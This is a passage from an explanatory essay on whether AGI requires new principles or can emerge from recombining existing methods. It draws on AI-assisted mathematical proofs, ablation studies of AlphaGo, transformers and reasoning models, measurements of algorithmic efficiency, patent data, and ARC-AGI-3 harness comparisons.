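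The companies' own figures are higher. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

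Neither company measured whether its models had invented a new method, and a model could lead a quarter of the work without inventing one. The figures are still useful for tracking a trend. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress, and think the laboratories are best placed to track it. They suggest that planners reconsider the longer forecasts if AI systems automate more than half of AI research.

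### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides stronger evidence of discovery, because a computer can check a proof. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug.

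Lean confirms that the code proves the theorem stated in the file, but someone has to check that this theorem matches the famous problem. The October and November results differ considerably in how thoroughly anyone has checked this.

| Result | State of checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model (October) | Many have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors |
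| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge with Claude (20 November) | Several independent checkers accepted it, and two tools matched its statement to the standard one |
| Proofs that VP and VNP differ, a 1979 conjecture about how hard some polynomials are to compute, by Anthropic and OpenAI separately (23 November) | Both have Lean proofs. In Anthropic's case, only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matches the conjecture |
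| A step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, by Nathaniel Craig with GPT-6 Astra (15 November) | Lean proofs accompany it, but major questions remain open |
| A quantum theory of gravity, by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran with GPT-6 Astra (25 November) | Nobody has verified it, and physicists dispute it |

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes all the November results, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has better evidence behind it than a news report. The day after it appeared, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of formal mathematics, jointly certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann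 Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of the checks. On 22 November a few extra checks were still running, but none of the finished ones had found an error, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million prize, had not yet decided whether to award it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

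Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together. Alpöge began with a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude contributed.

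The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The parts of the proof that people understand so far look more like a new connection. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who looked at an AI-made breakdown of the proof, said that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the past 50 years. If that is right, combining existing methods can achieve much more than most people expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But no one fully understands the proof yet, and it may also contain a new principle.

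Understanding AI also raises the question of whether the ability to solve such problems extends far beyond mathematics and programming. In AI research, part of the difficulty is the time and money needed to test ideas. Each run that Pelleriti and colleagues studied had 100 rounds. That many rounds would take less than two hours if each test took one minute, but almost six years if each test meant training a large model for three weeks, unless researchers could pay to run many tests at once. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and the reverse also happens. Proof search doesn't have this problem, because checking a proof takes the same amount of work whether or not its ideas would work elsewhere.

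### Whether the system must be able to invent first

Bouchard, who compiled the list of six unsolved problems, objects that this view assumes what it needs to explain. To invent the missing methods, a machine would need to generalize well and learn from little evidence, which are among the abilities AI lacks. People would therefore have to build a machine with those abilities before it could invent the missing methods.

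The objection is strong against the view that present models will do all the remaining work alone, but weaker if research consists of many jobs, some of which machines can already do. Genewein and colleagues note that AI could speed up its own development in many ways without fully automating it, and they think it plausible that models already do so by producing training data for later models.

Simple arithmetic shows how much such partial help could be worth. If machines take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

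1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Speeding up half of the work tenfold makes the whole only about 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up nine tenths of it makes the whole about 5.3 times as fast. The work left to people soon limits the pace. If that work is waiting for somebody to have the right idea, faster programming may hardly help. For example, if a method would take ten years to think of and three years to build and test, doing the building and testing ten times as fast shortens the total from 13 years to 10.3.

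The calculation assumes that the idea will take ten years no matter how many experiments people run, which is probably too pessimistic. Failed experiments can prompt new ideas, as they did with LSTM, and cheaper experiments would expose such failures sooner. So Bouchard may be right that current systems cannot supply a new principle but wrong to infer that they will not help people find one.

### The relativity test

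According to Free Press Journal (2026), Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a machine can invent at the highest level. The test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The date is well chosen. By 1911 Einstein already had the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The mathematics of curved spaces was in print, though he did not yet know how to use it. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. But nobody had the idea that matter curves space and time, or the equations for how it does so. Einstein's 1911 calculation of how far the Sun bends starlight gave half the value he reached in 1915, so a successful system would have to correct that result.

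Success would be strong evidence against the claim that AI can only recombine what is in its training data, unless general relativity itself counts as recombination. There is some case for counting it, since Einstein joined a physical principle to existing geometry. But if general relativity counts, it is hard to see what new principle AGI could need that would not count too.

The test would be difficult to run fairly. A single later textbook or editor's footnote in the training data could reveal the answer. So could the question, because asking for a theory in which gravity is geometry already includes most of the idea. Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, so the system might fail only because it had too little training data.

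A more relevant test would use the history of AI. Researchers could train a system on material from before 2014, give it computers to experiment with, and see whether it arrived at something like the transformer. Checking the answer would take fairly little computing, since the original designers trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The system would also have to work out for itself that the recurrent networks of the time needed replacing.

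## Whether past advances were recombinations

Few of the transformer's parts had been published before 2014. Attention for translation appeared in September 2014, residual connections in 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, in 2016. All three were available by June 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, so its designers had much less left to invent than they would have had before 2014. How much less matters because people who expect AGI to come from existing methods rely on cases like this one.

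### A test for novelty

Almost any advance can look old or new, depending on how much detail someone uses to describe it. A test for novelty therefore needs a rule for when two methods count as the same. One possible test has two steps.

1. List the parts of the system and cross out each one that somebody had already published doing the same job.
2. If only connections, settings and size remain, the advance is a recombination. If a mechanism or training rule remains, remove it or put the older alternative back. If the system then does no better than its predecessors, the advance depended on something new.

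The second step is an ablation, an experiment that removes components one at a time to measure what each contributes. The table shows what the first step crosses out for three of the best-known advances of the past decade.

| Advance | Parts already in print |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Learning by self-play (1959), convolutional networks (1980s), reinforcement learning that adjusts a network's choices directly (1992), Monte Carlo tree search (2006), networks that predict experts' Go moves (2014) |
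| Transformer (2017) | Paired networks that read one language and write another (2014), attention (2014), residual connections (2015), layer normalisation (2016) |
| Reasoning models (2024) | The same kind of reinforcement learning (1992), pre-trained transformers (2018), prompting models to write out intermediate steps (2021–22), training a model on its own correct solutions (2022) |

Schmidhuber would put several of these dates earlier.

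### AlphaGo

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They played thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, and spent more time on the moves that had led to wins. By 2015 these programs played like strong amateurs.

DeepMind added two networks. The policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to estimate from a position who would win. At each point in the search, AlphaGo explored the move with the highest total of

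Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a high P starts with a large bonus, which falls to a tenth of its original size after nine tries. By then, whether the search keeps choosing the move depends mainly on Q.

The value network is the hardest part to classify. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program had used a network to judge positions in 1992, but nobody had built one that judged Go positions well. DeepMind's first attempt failed because successive positions from one game are nearly identical and share a result, so the network memorised games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on a single position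 from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

The first step crosses out the value network if "the same job" means judging positions in any board game, which leaves a clever way to collect data, but the network stays on the list if the job is judging Go positions. The second step shows more clearly that, on this test, AlphaGo was a recombination. Without the value network it was far weaker but still stronger than earlier programs, because the policy network already improved the search so much. The full program was very good, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

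A better candidate for a new principle came in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It trained its network to predict the moves its own search selected. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Even this training loop resembles policy iteration, a 1960 method that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it.

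### The transformer

The first step leaves two features of the transformer, a refined form of attention and the absence of recurrence. Earlier translation systems had used attention to give a recurrent network direct access to the source sentence. The transformer keeps attention but has no recurrent network.

An LSTM processing a passage of 1,000 words has to take 1,000 steps in order, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A transformer in training can process all the words at once, which suits graphics processors, and information can pass from the first word to the last in one step. But it makes about a million comparisons between words. It also needs a separate signal for word order, since attention alone does not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

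The designers' ablations suggest that the refinements mattered less than this. Running eight attention mechanisms in parallel rather than one gained 0.9 points on a standard translation score, while the full system beat the previous best in English to German by more than two points, with much less training. The older parts were also essential. In 2021 Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas showed that stacked attention layers with nothing else between them soon give every word nearly the same output, and that residual connections prevent this.

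So the most important new thing about the transformer was that it left out recurrence. The test is awkward to apply here, because the only way to remove an omission is to put the recurrence back. Ankur Parikh and colleagues had also already used attention without recurrence in 2016, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2024 a group including Hochreiter reported that a redesigned LSTM, parts of which could be trained in parallel, scaled about as well as a transformer. If that holds at the largest sizes, the principle was training in parallel with a large memory, and dropping recurrence was one way to do it.

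### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published little about how it worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own reasoning model in January 2025. It trained its experimental model R1-Zero roughly as follows.

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, including its intermediate steps.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a further small reward for the correct format.
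3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes every word of the attempts with positive results more probable, and every word of the others less so.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. A rare success counts for more than a common one. Over the training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became much longer, and it often stopped to check or restart its work, though nobody had given it examples of this. Models occasionally check or restart their work after pre-training alone, so the reinforcement learning may mostly have made an existing behaviour more frequent.

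The first step of the test eliminates nearly everything. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a simple form of the same idea. They had a language model write out solutions, then trained it on those with the right answer. That leaves a better update rule, longer training and a stronger starting model. The starting model's strength mattered a great deal. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a model with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero has, it reached only 47%.

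DeepSeek also tried the more obvious combination, adding AlphaGo's tree search to a language model, but it did not work well. Go offers at most 361 moves per turn, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, and the team could not train a value network good enough to guide the search. An expert in 2022 could have listed the methods needed for a reasoning model and still have chosen the wrong combination.

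By this test, AlphaGo and reasoning models were recombinations, and the transformer was a borderline case. Someone who defined "the same job" more narrowly could reasonably call all three new. The dates of past advances are just as debatable. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that forecasts from the spacing of past breakthroughs, dates chain of thought to 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but researchers had published the idea about two years earlier.

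### How fast training became more efficient

A list of parts also does not show how much each one contributed. One way to measure this is by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same result as an older one.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and could use 231 of them. All came from standard tests of predicting text. The study assumed that a model's error depends on its number of weights N and its amount of training data D, and that better methods make both count for more every year:

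error = A / (N e^(gt))^α + B / (D e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. By this estimate, the computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Computers improve much more slowly, but Ho and colleagues found that extra computing contributed more to progress than better methods did.

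The formula assumes that every laboratory's methods improve smoothly over time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that this is clearly false, since some laboratories have better methods than others, and that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The original study also tried versions in which some methods benefit more than others from scale. These fitted the data almost as well, so the study could not determine from the historical record whether the gains came from many inventions or from a few that grew more valuable with scale.

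### Tracing the gain to particular changes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to investigate which changes made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues' rate implies that efficiency increased about 22,000-fold over that period.

The researchers began with ablations on a small transformer, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more computing the network then needed to reach the same error. The components included the normalisation, the way of marking word order and the optimiser, which turns error signals into changes to the weights. Most of the modern components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTM to transformer, multiplied to a factor of 21.7. When the researchers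 measured all the changes at once, the gain was only a factor of 7.9, because some of the improvements overlapped.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million weights. No model of text can reach zero error, since the next word is never fully predictable. Above that floor, the errors followed two curves, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

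LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponents matter most. Because the transformer's error falls faster, the computing an LSTM needs to catch up grows faster than the transformer's own. The ratio between them is proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

so each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments the advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target became harder. When the researchers undid four improvements made after 2017, the transformer's exponent hardly changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. Those improvements are worth about the same at any size.

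Extending the curves to the size of typical notable models in 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Estimated saving in computing | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The savings multiply to about 3,360, and each share is proportional to the logarithm of its saving. The advance in the second row corrected a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most extra computing on larger models, so that 100 times more computing would mean a model about 29 times larger but only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each for the same increase in computing. This correction added no new part or principle, so it doesn't fit well into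 any category in the test for novelty.

The transformer looks decisive in the table partly because of the year chosen. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, from less than tenfold in the smallest experiments to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, whereas some other changes save the same fraction of computing, such as half, at every scale. Much of the rapid progress found by measuring efficiency against an LSTM each year therefore came from using one 2017 design on ever larger computers, though it might look like the result of a steady stream of inventions.

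The exact figures are uncertain because the extrapolation covers several powers of ten. If the gap between the exponents were a quarter smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were a quarter larger, the total would be 35,860. In either case, the two largest changes still account for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTMs. In training, error signals went back only 32 word fragments through the LSTM, while the transformer could use 128 at once. On the other hand, counting operations leaves out the time saved by processing words in parallel, one of the transformer's main attractions.

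### Many small changes

In Google DeepMind's report on the path beyond AGI, Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view. Citing a 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues, they write that efficiency gains come largely from many incremental changes and less from breakthroughs like the transformer.

Their claim has some support from image recognition. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun had published in 1989. According to Ho and colleagues, he cut its errors by 60% by updating only the training methods and keeping the network the same size. For language models, the ablations are evidence against the claim, because the small changes together had so little effect.

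In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested changes to the training data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not. They chose a representative public model design and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. By their estimate, six years of better designs reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better data reduced it by a factor of 12. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering, for example by training a program to pick out the pages from which models learn most. Together, the newest design and the newest data reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

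The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han's period begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study could not include the introduction of the transformer, the largest change in the other study. Together, the experiments suggest that one large change in 2017 was followed by many modest ones, a good number of them to data. Patel and Han also warn that small experiments understate the effect of the modest changes. Several of these changes stop long training runs from breaking down or let a model fit on the available chips, and without them a transformer could not have benefited so much from scale.

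These measurements don't show whether a change was new. Filtering saved a lot of computing even though it is an old idea, and many original ideas have saved none. The measured gains were very uneven, so anyone who claims that AGI needs only small improvements to known methods should specify which improvements will become more valuable with scale.

### Invention in general

Other technologies also build on old parts. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) examined United States patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners describe what is novel about an invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. When an examiner needs a new code, the patent office also applies it to earlier patents that fit, so the codes are consistent across two centuries.

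A patent with codes A and B reuses a combination if an earlier patent also had both. It introduces a new combination if A and B had each been used before but never together, and a new technology if it needed a code nobody had used before. Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents had at least two codes. About 60% introduced a new combination and 40% reused an old one, and these shares stayed almost constant throughout, but new codes became much rarer after about 1870. *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* (2015) likewise found that wholly new technologies are rare, though by its count the reuse of existing technologies had recently overtaken new combinations.

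These figures depend on how the codes are assigned, just as the test for novelty depends on what counts as "the same job". The patent for recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering practical, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class of technology. By this measure it looks like a fairly narrow combination, though few biologists would call it a minor one. The study also doesn't measure quality, so a patent for a slightly better toothbrush counts as much as one for the laser.

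The 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion possible pairs and 700 trillion possible sets of three, while the office had granted fewer than ten million patents by 2010. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as crosses between old ones, like a plant breeder's crosses between varieties. Because possible crosses are so plentiful, growth in the model is limited by how many candidates people can develop into something usable. Weitzman's example, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, was Thomas Edison's light bulb, for which the idea of a filament was easy but Edison had to try thousands of materials.

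### How hard the combination is to find

If nearly every invention is a recombination, the claim that AGI will be one provides very little information. It would be true whether AGI is built next year or in 2100. The claim is useful only if it also specifies how many combinations are worth trying, what resources each trial takes, and whether a half-right combination produces promising results.

The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones (2021) repeats the remark in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and works out what happens if each recipe's value is random and only the best one matters. With one standard distribution, in which very good recipes are rare, the best of 1,000 is about 7.5 times as good as the average and the best of a million about 14.4 times, so testing a thousand times as many recipes less than doubles the result.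 New ingredients help more, because each one doubles the number of possible recipes, but someone still has to test those recipes.

Researchers do not combine methods at random, and the three AI advances suggest that they can choose quite well which ones to combine. In each case, somebody found the combination soon after the last part was published. AlphaGo came about a year after the first good networks for predicting Go moves, the transformer a year after layer normalisation, and o1 about two years after its main ingredients.

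That is encouraging for people who expect AGI to come from recombination. But like Schmidhuber's list of precedents, this one includes only successes, so it would omit a valuable combination that nobody has thought of in 50 years. The short gaps also fit badly with the claim that all the parts of AGI have been available since the early 1990s, because somebody should have combined them by now. Schmidhuber answers that the last part was cheap computing.

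The curves for the LSTM and the transformer give his answer some support. They cross at about 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would do better. A 1991 workstation running ten million operations per second would have needed about 12 days to reach that point. The crossing point is a rough guess, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves only to results above 10¹⁶ operations. Still, it suggests that someone who had built a transformer in 1991 might have tested it fairly and given it up.

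Researchers could make the same mistake today. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that looks ordinary or even harmful in a small experiment may be the one that improves most with scale, and that finding out can take a lot of computing. Edison could test a filament by switching on the current, but for AI researchers, Weitzman's limit on processing ideas is partly a limit on hardware.

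## Whether combining components is itself an unsolved problem

AlphaGo, the transformer and the first reasoning models each combined a handful of published methods. AGI might need dozens, and the difficulty of making components work together may grow much faster than their number. If so, researchers could have every necessary component and still need years to combine them.

Clune argued in 2019 that combining the components of AGI is itself an unsolved problem. He listed possible components, including attention, replay memory, planning algorithms, world models and theory of mind, in a table he called "very partial". He thought his colleagues rarely mentioned how they would combine the pieces after collecting them all. He then proposed that programs should search for both the parts and their arrangement.

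### The case against assembly by hand

Clune gives three reasons why combining components would be hard. They can fit together in a vast number of ways. They also interact, so a version of a module that works well with some modules may fail with others. Finally, a system with dozens or hundreds of parts is very hard to debug when many of them are networks that are hard to interpret.

The table has 58 entries, which make 1,653 pairs. The number of different sets of ten is

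58! / (10! × 48!) ≈ 52 billion

Testing every set, at one an hour, would take about six million years, even without trying different settings or connections. The count of 58 is approximate because some entries are broad classes and others are examples of those classes.

But nobody has to test every set. A researcher who adds one part at a time, always keeping the one that helps most, needs 58 tests to choose the first part, 57 for the second and 535 in total for all ten. This can miss two parts that help only together, but testing every pair adds just 1,653 tests. Researchers can also use judgement to rule out parts that don't suit the task, such as a method for matching sounds to pictures when building a chess program.

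Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is another way to avoid trying every combination. Even if each of a million weights could only be on or off, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible settings, yet training finds a good one because a single calculation shows which way to adjust every weight. Researchers can sometimes use gradient descent to choose a network's components too. In 2018 Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang gave each candidate operation in a network an adjustable share of the output, let training change the shares, and kept the operations with the largest shares. Their search took a few days on one graphics processor, while some earlier searches had taken thousands of processor-days. A year later Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a random search among the same designs did about as well, which suggests that the results were good mostly because people had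 picked good candidates.

Gradient descent can help combine components only when a system can use each one to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a network can blend two image filters in any proportion, but a designer usually has to make a yes-or-no choice about whether a program will search ahead before it acts.

Interactions between components are harder to avoid than large numbers of components. In their case for connected specialists, Liao and colleagues leave out much of this problem by assuming that the router makes few serious mistakes. Training the specialists on more data would not correct those mistakes. If the router sends one task in ten to a specialist that cannot do it, the system will fail on about a tenth of its tasks, however good the specialists become at their own tasks.

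Clune also thought that scientific careers discourage researchers from combining components, because they reward small teams for publishing a few papers a year. Joining all the parts might take a large team years or decades, as the Apollo programme did. In 2019 even DeepMind and OpenAI mostly worked in smaller groups on separate projects. This has since become less of an obstacle at the largest companies. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 contributors. A university group would still find it hard to spend five years on one system.

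### Six improvements to one algorithm

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest controlled experiment on combining components. It combined six published improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images.

DQN estimates the total future reward that each possible action will lead to. After an action, the training program adjusts the estimate toward a target:

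target = r + γ × max q

Here r is the reward just received, q is the network's estimate for an action in the next situation, and max picks the action with the highest estimate. The discount γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The program stores its last million steps and trains on random samples of them.

Each of the six improvements addresses a different weakness.

- **Double Q-learning** corrects estimates that are too high. If two actions are both worth 5 but the network puts them at 4 and 6, the maximum is 6. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one network and values it with another, which is less likely to make the same mistake.
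- **Prioritised replay** trains more often on stored steps where the estimate was far from the target.
- **Dueling networks** estimate separately how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action would make it.
- **Multi-step learning** adds up the real rewards from several steps, three in this case, before relying on an estimate.
- **Distributional learning** predicts how probable different totals are, where DQN predicts only their average.
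- **Noisy networks** add random variation to the weights so that the program tries unusual actions, and training can reduce the variation later.

Hessel and colleagues scored each agent so that random play earned 0% and a human expert 100%, then took the median over 57 games. DQN scored 79%, and Rainbow, with all six improvements, scored 223%. After 7 million frames of play, Rainbow matched DQN's best score over 200 million frames.

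The team then removed one part at a time. The table compares the effect of each removal with the scores of simpler agents that used the same part.

| Part | Score of a simpler agent with it | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | 117% | Little change in the median |
| Prioritised replay | 140%, with double Q-learning | Large drop |
| Dueling networks | 151%, with double Q-learning | No significant change in the median |
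| Multi-step learning | No comparable score | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | 164% | No change for 40 million frames, then a clear drop |
| Noisy networks | 118% | Lower median, but slightly better in some games |

The parts' gains overlapped a good deal. The five parts with scores raised the median by a total of 219 points, each measured against the agent it was added to. Rainbow, which combines all six parts, raised it by only 144 points over DQN. Medians don't add up exactly, and some of the scores come from other papers, but the difference is large.

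Double Q-learning shows how such an overlap can arise. In Rainbow, the distributional part could represent only reward totals between −10 and +10, so the network underestimated the real totals, which were often above 10. Hessel and colleagues think this offset the overestimation that double Q-learning was supposed to correct, and that double Q-learning might matter again if the range were wider. This would have been hard to predict from the original papers on the two methods.

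Joining the parts also took some adjustment. For example, the team changed prioritised replay to rank steps by the error in the predicted probabilities. They had too many possible settings to search, so they tuned the most sensitive ones by hand. This took skill but required no new principle. The six parts were unusually compatible because they all fitted the same basic algorithm.

Even so, the experiment covered only 13 of the 64 possible subsets of the six parts, counting the simpler agents. A full run took about ten days per game on one graphics processor, so trying every subset once on all 57 games would have taken 100 years on one processor, or just over five weeks on a thousand.

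In 2019 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues produced a version of Rainbow that needed far less play, and *CURL* (2020) attributes the improvement to better settings. In 2021 Johan Obando-Ceron and Pablo Samuel Castro tested Rainbow's parts on smaller problems and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argued that such tests can reveal different interactions. DeepMind's Agent57, which added memory and new ways of exploring to an existing agent, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in 2020. DreamerV3, a 2023 program that plans with a learned world model, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. Combining parts kept working, although both programs had to train separately on each game or task.

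### Architectures for a whole mind

Since the 1970s, other researchers have tried to join memory, reasoning, perception and action in a single design, called a cognitive architecture.

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. A Soar program uses if-then rules to store its knowledge of how to act. When the rules don't determine what to do next, the program sets a new goal of resolving the deadlock, then saves the solution as another rule so that it won't have to solve the same problem again. Later versions added reinforcement learning, mental imagery, and memories for facts and past episodes.

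In 1997 Soar programs flew about 700 simulated missions over two days in an American military exercise. They relied on more than 5,000 rules that people had written. A later Soar program learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English.

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at the same university, is mainly a theory of the human mind. It connects separate modules for vision, movement, facts and goals through a set of rules. The formula for how available a fact is in memory is

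B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−0.5))

where tⱼ is the time since the fact's jth use, and the time needed to recall it is proportional to e^(−B). A fact used only once therefore takes twice as long to recall when four times as much time has passed. Formulas like this let researchers predict how quickly people respond and what mistakes they make. Anderson's theory also guided the design of software for teaching algebra. A RAND trial in 147 American schools found no clear benefit in the software's first year, but a gain of about eight percentile points for high-school students in the second.

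Goertzel's OpenCog, which began in 2008, came closest to a direct attempt at AGI. Its reasoning program, its evolutionary learner and its system for directing attention all worked on one shared network of knowledge, as his idea of cognitive synergy requires. Developers used OpenCog to control virtual pets, to help run conversations with robots and to analyse biological data. It never demonstrated the large general gain that Goertzel expected from synergy. He and his colleagues decided the software was too slow and awkward for large-scale work, and rebuilt it as Hyperon, with a new programming language called MeTTa. They released an early version in 2024, but Hyperon has so far produced no results comparable to those of the leading language models.

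These limits may have come from weak parts, since people had to write much of the knowledge by hand and the programs perceived the world poorly. Goertzel puts more weight on scale, and none of these projects had anything like the money or computing power of a modern AI company. The parts may also have been arranged wrongly, or some principle may have been missing. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of the developers of ACT-R, set out a "standard model of the mind" that described what their architectures had in common, including a working memory connected to separate long-term memories. Decades of independent work had led to similar designs, which shows that the researchers agreed but not that the arrangement was right.

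In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues described language-model agents in terms borrowed from Soar. The text in front of the model is its working memory, saved files are its long-term memory, and the harness runs a loop in which the model chooses each action. These agents can write large programs and help with research, which no Soar program could do. Their arrangement is similar to Soar's, but the language model at the center is a much stronger component, so weak components probably caused much of the earlier trouble.

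The comparison also suggests that much of the integration now happens during training. A language model keeps its facts, grammar and problem-solving habits in one set of weights, whereas the builders of Soar and ACT-R designed separate stores and the connections between them. Developers still have to integrate what remains outside the weights, mainly tools and lasting memory.

### One model, two harnesses

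ARC-AGI-3 offers a way to measure how much this outside arrangement matters. Each of its environments is a small game with several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines the score for a level as

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system takes and h is the number a typical successful human player needed on a first attempt. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that a system completed 62.7% of the levels. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

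The best of the leading models scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test appeared in March 2026. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One board takes up 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold about 42 boards.

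OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation so it can continue. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. The staff had at first wondered whether their models were unusually bad at these games. This is a small example of Clune's worry about debugging, because a fault in how the system handled memory had looked like poor reasoning.

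In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort, and the table shows four of them.

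| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
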